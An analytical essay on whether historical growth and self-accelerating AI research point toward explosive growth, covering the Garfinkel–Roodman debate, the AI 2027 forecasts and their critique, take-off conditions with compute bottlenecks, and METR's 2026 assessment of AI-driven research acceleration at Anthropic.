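Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* challenges the claim that growth accelerated throughout the period from the first farmers to the twentieth century. He first objects that world population figures before 1500 are largely guesses. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%. When he regressed population growth on population size for the years up to 1700, the interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, so he could not reject exponential growth before the industrial revolution.

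Garfinkel also objects that a step fits about as well as a smooth curve. Growth could have been slow and irregular for millennia and then risen to a much higher rate over a few centuries. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind, most people had no schooling, and organised research hardly existed. Industrial societies differ in all these respects, so a single equation need not cover both. Part of the rise between 1500 and 1800 may also have come from a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. If the step is over, the record provides little evidence about further acceleration.

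The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth must have sped up before 1700. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimates are that population grew roughly fortyfold over those ten thousand years. But he acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If growth between AD 1 and 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth before AD 1, which is much closer to the estimates.

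Roodman tested his fit for errors of this kind. He shifted the whole series up or down by amounts based on one set of published error margins (100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700). B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. But because the test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, it does not cover the case that matters most to Garfinkel, in which the figure for AD 1 is too low while the earlier ones are about right.

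Roodman replied that any B above zero leads to a singularity, so evidence against Kremer's B of 1 does not settle the question. He also criticised people in the debate for claiming that a model fits history well without saying how they measure the fit. Without a stated model of the errors, any curve can fit any data. The criticism is fair, but his own model, which does specify its errors, fails his tests in the nineteenth century, and he accepts that acceleration may have come in episodes.

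The wide interval in Garfinkel's regression is consistent with both views, since it extends from a slight slowing to almost the value that Roodman prefers. The choice between them matters less for a forecast than it first appears. Christiano argued that if accelerations happen for reasons nobody can specify, it is sensible to expect another at about the historical rate. Garfinkel's view supports more caution, because a step caused by fossil fuels, schooling and organised science need not be followed by another. As Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes, a new growth mode raises the question of whether a still faster one is possible, which cannot be answered from the old data.

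### Making labour reproducible

AI might restore the feedback from output to labour that ended when fertility fell. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that over the past ten thousand years more output led to more labour, capital and technology, which together had increasing returns. After fertility fell, more output no longer led to more labour, which helps to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

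Suppose output is Y = A·K^0.3·L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%. If AI systems and robots can do all the work that people do, an economy can build more labour just as it builds more machines. Doubling both then doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling.

This step alone gives exponential growth. With technology fixed, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and reinvesting a constant share of output makes that stock grow at a constant rate. Growth accelerates only if technology also improves, and it becomes hyperbolic if higher output speeds up that improvement, for example by funding more AI researchers.

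This process can continue even if research becomes much harder. In Roodman's model with several inputs, a parameter φ measures how each advance affects the productivity of further research spending, and a negative value means ideas get harder to find. He estimates φ at about −3 using American data for 1930 to 2015. If natural resources are fixed and account for a tenth of production, growth in his example remains explosive for any φ above −9, because growing output pays for ever larger research budgets. This result requires labour to be reproducible. If people must still do some essential part of the work, their number again limits growth.

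Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, so output doesn't have to become infinite to meet the definition. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, growth passes that rate about six years before the date at which the curve goes to infinity. An economy could reach 30% and then run short of energy, materials or permission to build, and it would still have changed far faster than at any time on record.

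The historical fit, with its singularity date of 2047, is weaker support for this argument than it appears. It is mainly useful as evidence against assuming that growth can't change much because it has been steady in living memory. World output grew hundreds of times more slowly ten thousand years ago than it does now, and both a hyperbola and a sequence of steps include large accelerations. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions also gives some support to the idea that more minds produce faster progress, which the AI version of the argument depends on.

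But the data come from an economy in which extra minds had to be born and raised. They contain no information about how cheaply AI can replace a worker, which tasks will still need people, or how quickly anyone can build power stations and chip factories. B = 0.55 reflects the time it took to raise and feed a generation, and a feedback loop that runs through factories, or only through AI research on software, could have a very different value. The model would also have given the date of 2047 if nobody had ever built a computer and output had followed the same path, so the date isn't a forecast of AI. Direct evidence would have to come from the new loop, such as signs that AI is replacing labour across most of the economy and that the resulting output is paying for more AI at a rising rate.

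## AI 2027 and models of self-accelerating AI research

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and soon has systems far more capable than any person. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 along with the models behind its dates. Part of the acceleration in those models comes from a curve on which METR's time horizon doubles faster and faster, even if AI does none of the research. This curve shares a weakness with the 1960 population formula, because it reaches infinity whatever the cause of growth. The rest of the acceleration comes from AI speeding up the people who build it. This feedback can be modelled without a fitted curve, and whether it accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder.

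### Doublings that get shorter

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They define this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and that is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

The simpler AI 2027 forecasting method extends METR's trend. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start", but the forecast also allows for departures from it. It begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth from there, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential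 case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

T + 0.9·T + 0.9²·T + … + 0.9^(n−1)·T = 10·T·(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The term 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds 10·T. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent b of about 0.15.

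Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the required horizon from March 2025, before counting any speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
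|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. Meeting it takes more than two years longer on the exponential curve, but only eight months longer on the superexponential curve.

The full simulation drew most of its inputs from wide distributions. It added a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one month for models that companies had not yet released. It also let AI speed up research along the way in every branch, so even the branch labelled exponential accelerated. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

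### The critique of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The main objection was that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to expect this particular curve.

Their two main reasons were that METR's doubling time had fallen from about seven months to three and a half since 2024, and that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than the step from one day to two. titotal replied that a recent speed-up in a handful of points is compatible with many curves, and that long tasks may be especially hard for language models because there are fewer worked examples to learn from. The 10% figure also implies that AI will go from one-month to two-month tasks in a little under two-thirds of the time it takes to go from one day to two. Nobody had measured that ratio, and the original simulation allowed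 no uncertainty in the 10%.

Lifland and Jurkovic later withdrew another argument, that the trend was steeper than it looked because companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. If companies held older models longer before release, older and newer models were developed further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked.

Because the series has a finite sum, its starting point also has little effect on when the curve reaches a given threshold. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings but delays reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months. When a reader made this change in the actual simulation, the most likely date stayed in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because the other branches depend on the starting point. Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also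 lower the probability of superexponential growth, since the case for it is stronger at long horizons. This is a reasonable defence of the probability, but it doesn't explain the shape of the curve.

titotal also extended the forecast's median curves backwards and found that they matched METR's earlier data poorly once the research speed-ups were included. With different parameters, the same kind of curve fits those data well. So does another three-parameter curve that titotal made up for the comparison. The first becomes infinite before 2030, and the second gives a horizon of a few months in that year.

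Lifland put more weight on the "benchmarks and gaps" method, which starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. He and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, and projected that models would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, in 2026. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores models already had, which implied that models would never reach 1.5. An estimate from such early data is no more trustworthy than the assumed ceiling. The simulation used neither fit, because the forecasters entered their own estimates of when models would reach this milestone directly.

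### The revised forecast and its record so far

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. One error overstated the speed-up from AI during the years before the superhuman coder. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway was supposed to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06.

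They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal worried that readers would mistake guesses for research because they came with a simulation. Both have a point. Publishing the code allowed a critic to find the errors, but a correction of more than two years shows that the month originally forecast was of little use.

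Lifland's first revision, in May 2025, moved the median by 18 months, to February 2029. About 13 of those months came from a better account of diminishing returns to research, in which each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. Another five came from making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones.

Later results have not tested the 10% assumption. For April 2026, thirteen months after the start, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours and the superexponential curve gives 2.4 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least three hours, so both curves were too low. The two curves differ by half an hour, which is much less than METR's measurement error, and METR had also changed its task suite in the meantime.

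The AI 2027 scenario was faster than either curve. According to Naam, it implied a horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026, and its authors now say that events are tracking it more closely than they expected. Extrapolations from Epoch Capabilities Index scores partly support them, giving about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. But these are only extrapolations, and on OpenAI's internal tasks the July horizon was about 15 minutes, the value from which Lifland and Jurkovic had started on METR's tasks. Whether the scenario is nearly on schedule or far behind therefore depends on the measure used.

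The group replaced the whole model in December 2025 and has since moved its dates earlier again. AI Productivity (2026) reports that the update for the first quarter of 2026 moved the headline median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's own median from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates are for the "automated coder" milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, so they can't be compared directly with dates from the earlier model. Part of the shift came from adopting METR's new task suite, which shows a steeper trend.

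### When AI research sustains its own acceleration

A take-off condition can be derived from how research works, with no curve fitted to past capabilities. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let Q be all the research input so far. With returns to research r,

A = Q^r,

in units where both start at 1. To double A, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r). If r is 0.7, that is a factor of 2.7, and if r is 1.3, it is a factor of 1.7. Each doubling therefore costs more research than the last, and with a fixed number of human researchers progress slows down for any r.

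Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every time A doubles, the chips do twice as much research per month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much input as the last one but gets it twice as fast, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1. In the following simulation, the first doubling takes a year. All figures are in months.

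| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.3 | 12 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 45 |

*The AI explosion might never happen* gives the usual names for the outcomes, a "software singularity" if r is above 1 and a "software fizzle" if r is below 1. Even the fizzle brings a 32-fold gain in ten years. With r at 1.3, the doubling times form a geometric series like the one in AI 2027 and add up to 81 months. AI 2027's 10% reduction in each successive doubling time corresponds to an r of 1.18, if the time horizon doubles whenever software efficiency does. AI 2027's curve therefore isn't absurd as a description of fully automated research. However, Lifland and Jurkovic applied it from March 2025, before research was fully automated, and added the effect of AI research separately.

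The calculation assumes that each gain helps with the next one immediately. In practice a company first has to train a new model, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each generation takes rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes at least three months, for example, an r of 1.3 still gives growth much faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

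It also assumes that AI does all the research work. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and nothing can substitute for that tenth, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software: the same chips do more research, and fewer tasks remain for people.

### When experiments need scarce compute

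AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the pace of progress as

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and F combines them into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further gains easier or harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If labour were the only input, r would equal λ/(1 − φ), and the condition would still be r > 1.

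How F behaves depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, this time between labour and compute:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). Suppose that γ is one half, that K and L both start at 1, and that automation then multiplies labour while the chips stay the same.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Condition for take-off |
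|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | r > 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | r > 1 |

With σ at 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers get only about twice as much done, because they have to share the same chips. Lasting acceleration would then require φ above 1. But with φ above 1, a constant team of humans would also make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

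A bottleneck of this kind still allows a burst of progress first. If the weight on compute were 0.1 instead of one half, the limit on research effort at σ = 0.5 would be ten times the starting level instead of twice. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such an episode a growth spurt and describe another way it could end. If training a model has two stages that use equal resources, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as faster code, and worse at designing new architectures, so a spurt followed by a stall seems quite possible. AI could also get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other work.

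The fixed stock of chips is an assumption. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if software alone can't sustain acceleration, a loop that includes chip design and chip production will very likely sustain it eventually. That loop would run more slowly because building factories takes time.

### Estimates of returns and substitution

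In *Estimating idea production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed methods for estimating the returns to research from historical data. According to Whitfill and Wu, they found it possible that r exceeds 1 for software, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue from empirical evidence that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

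Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024, compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have bought much more compute per employee, and σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate σ at 2.58, a value that would allow take-off.

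They then allowed for the growth of frontier models. An experiment that tells a company something about its next model may have to be nearly as large as that model, so progress may depend on the number of near-frontier experiments rather than the raw amount of compute. When they added training compute to the regression, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

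The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second regression, this assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation, where it cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount moved with relative prices. The headcounts include operations and product staff. A later estimate from Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, gives a very different ratio for 2024, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The error would not matter if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

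### Measuring the loop as it is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, when people still do much of the research. They multiply three responses:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, which is r;
- how much research effort rises with AI capability;
- how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of these terms exceeds 1. The first term is the logarithm of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, about threefold, divided by the logarithm of the growth in research inputs, also about threefold, which gives 1. The third comes from the relationship between training compute and the ECI, in which tripling effective compute adds about 7 points. To reach the threshold, a tripling of efficiency must therefore triple research effort through those 7 points, so each point must increase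 research effort by about 15%.

The estimate of the actual response is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to a 9% gain per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. At that strength, tripling efficiency raises research effort by a factor of only 1.9.

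Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28 in the same formula. A strength of 1 would require AI to have made research about 12 times as productive over those 16 points. The average may understate the current response, though, because recent models seem to help researchers much more per point than earlier ones did.

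In September 2026 Naam estimated a wider gap, writing that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth without a conceptual breakthrough. He notes that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in its research showed the model collaborating on or leading over 90% of tasks but completing none of them autonomously.

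### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Eth and Davidson ask what happens after AI has taken over the research, whereas Naam and Cunningham et al. measure the loop before that point. The two stages can be connected using the model from Cunningham et al., who suggest that each ECI point raises research effort by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 for the value of better models relative to more copies. With the other two terms as before, the strength of the loop depends on that share of spending.

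| Share of research spending on AI labour | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98 to 1.95 |

The 10% row matches Naam's range, and the 100% row is compatible with Eth and Davidson's conclusion. One can therefore consistently believe that the loop is several times too weak today and that full automation would make it self-sustaining. But the last row ignores experiments, which will take a large part of the budget for as long as research needs them. The share is also the least known number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it, only OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. When the share changes that fast, an estimate can be out of date before it is published.

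The value of r is almost as uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress in Cunningham and colleagues' table range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If the true figure is 10 and research inputs triple, r is 2.1. That alone would lower the threshold to 7% per ECI point, below the reported 9%. But a tripling of effective compute would then also be worth fewer ECI points than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, because compute and algorithms together account for the same 14 points a year. After this correction, with training compute growing 4.5 times a year, the loop has a strength of 0.47 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 0.67 if they improve tenfold.

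All of these returns also come from years when compute grew quickly. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. If new algorithms help mainly on ever larger training runs, then the discoveries of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would stop helping, and the historical r would be too high an estimate for a software-only take-off. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they knew large runs were coming. With compute fixed, they might have looked for different ones.

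Past data can't distinguish between these explanations, because labour, compute and algorithms all grew together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to vary the amount of AI labour, and the cheapest would be to ask research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

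## Anthropic's capability index in 2025 and 2026, and whether AI caused its speed-up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, looking for signs of this feedback loop in the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI. It is unsure of both conclusions, and would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

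The faster rate comes from a fit to benchmark scores, whereas the attribution to AI is based on interviews, usage records and internal research data. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the attribution evidence that METR found most informative.

### A change of slope

Anthropic measures its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company introduced AECI in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Both indexes use an item response model, but according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI combines public benchmarks with internal ones. So outsiders can't recalculate it.

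METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index (AECI) have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The first sign of a change could also have been a one-off jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, while Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, was only 1.0 point above it. If growth had become 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, the frontier would have risen above the old line by about 12 points a year, which is about 6 points by the time of Mythos Preview. A one-off jump of 6 points would explain Mythos Preview's score equally well. The two explanations predict different scores by October 2026, when the faster slope would put new models about 12 points above the old line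 and a one-off jump would leave them 6 points above it.

Only scores from unreleased models could settle the question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a step at Mythos with no other change in the rate. METR also had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The case for a lasting change of slope therefore depends heavily on a few scores that outsiders cannot check. The date of the change is also uncertain, because Anthropic included Opus 4.6 in the straight line even though it released that model four months after October 2025.

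Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. It is well outside the 95% interval, which covers the uncertainty within one analysis but not the choice between analyses. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

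### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one obvious cause of the acceleration. To judge the remaining causes, it used records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, as well as about fifteen interviews. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The figure applies to October 2026, not to the whole period since the slope changed. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic had similarly attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people involved. By these accounts, the change of slope did not begin with AI speeding up AI research. Human advances may have started the faster growth and AI may have sustained it,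 but the index would look the same if the human advances had continued.

The most dramatic but least reliable evidence from staff comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

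Asking people how much faster AI makes them can also exaggerate its benefit. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but might never have made the chart without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, surveyed between February and April, how much more value they created with AI. Cunningham and colleagues used the reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times to estimate the strength of the loop, though the answers were about older models and came mostly from people outside Anthropic.

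Code output gives a different estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a main author on METR's time-horizon study, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

In a simple model, an eightfold rise in code could double research output. Suppose research output is C^s·N^(1−s), where C is code, N is all other work and s is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2.0 if coding took a third of the time and 2.8 if it took half.

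The result depends on researchers being able to replace other work with more code. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, even instant coding can only double output, because researchers can at most double the time they spend on everything else. Most of an eightfold rise in code would then be wasted. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader suggests that easier coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

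#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and many of the findings did. According to thezvi, the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data.

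Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap. This reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important step. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

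### What 80% of the increase means

A rate 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 90 per cent. Eighty per cent of that increase is 72 per cent, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. This result varies considerably within the ranges METR gives.

| Overall rate, compared with the old one | AI's share of the increase | Rate from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
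| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.6 |

These figures cover all progress, including progress from larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the search for better algorithms, its effect on that search must be larger than its effect on overall progress. Epoch AI estimates that across the industry, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so algorithms supply about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to be 2.8 times as fast as before to raise the overall rate by 72% on its own. That brings METR's estimate a little closer to the staff polls, though 12 is still far too high.

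### Other explanations

Higher spending could explain Anthropic's speed-up. The company's revenue run rate rose about 13-fold in the year to the end of July 2026. It could have spent the extra revenue on researchers, experiments and training data without making its training runs grow faster, so METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out.

A rough calculation suggests that growth in ordinary research inputs could explain much more of the speed-up than the 20% that METR leaves for all causes other than AI. If research inputs and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, and inputs then began to grow 13-fold a year, as fast as revenue, algorithmic progress would become about 2.3 times as fast. That would explain some 60% of the increase in the overall rate. This may overstate the share, because research inputs probably grew more slowly than revenue, and part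 of the spending went on AI agents, which METR would count as AI's contribution. METR also saw Anthropic's headcount and compute figures, so it was able to check how much inputs had grown.

Another possible cause is that Anthropic was catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can adopt methods others have already proved and improve faster than the frontier for a while. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Catching up is a weaker explanation for 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's public index. If catching up were the main cause, Anthropic's growth should have slowed by then.

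METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Data from the rest of the industry give this little support. Epoch AI dates the previous speed-up at the frontier to April 2024, so METR's comparison period was already fast for the industry. Anthropic's old slope of 13.6 AECI points a year is also close to the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models since September 2024, though the two scales may not be equivalent.

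The index could exaggerate the change. Newer benchmarks may stretch AECI's scale too, and outsiders can't test for this on benchmarks they can't see. Anthropic could address this objection by publishing the slope for a fixed set of benchmarks that it used throughout the period. AECI also measures mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR accepts that this may overstate real improvement, and the slow growth of task horizons inside OpenAI suggests that the overstatement could be large.

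### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. A private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the main indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

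KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

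Anthropic has since estimated the speed-up in its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models. The estimate was at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. These figures measure how much faster progress has become overall, not how much of the increase is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast overall for AI alone to have doubled it. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with the view that AI has not doubled the pace by itself. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research, and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

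Anthropic also tracks how much of its research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company described its R&D Automation Index, which estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of research work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise this work, and even if Claude leads a large share of tasks, research may not speed up much if the remaining tasks delay the rest.

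Forecasts from the automation index depend on the choice of curve as much as other forecasts do. If the February share was exactly 1%, a straight line through the two values reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 92% by the first of those dates. Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation thezvi quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks research could be close to full automation by the end of that year. Two values are not enough to tell which path is right, or whether the share will level off well below 100% because some work still needs people.

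### One speed-up and two kinds of loop

Even if METR's attribution is correct, a single increase can't show whether the loop will sustain itself. The take-off condition depends on how each gain affects the next, and one measurement of AI's contribution gives only the size of the first gain.

In this invented example, AI adds 0.72 to the pace of progress in the year to October 2026. The better models then allow AI to raise the pace again in each later year, and q is the ratio of each addition to the one before. Other causes stay constant.

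| Ratio q | Pace to October 2026 | To October 2027 | To October 2028 | To October 2029 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Stays at 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Approaches 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | Rises steadily |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 | Rises ever faster |

All four rows are consistent with METR's result. If q is 0.5, the effect fades and the company settles into a faster but constant pace. If q is 1.5, AI's contribution keeps compounding. Research could also become so much harder that the pace falls, as it would if AI had mostly helped with a batch of easy improvements.

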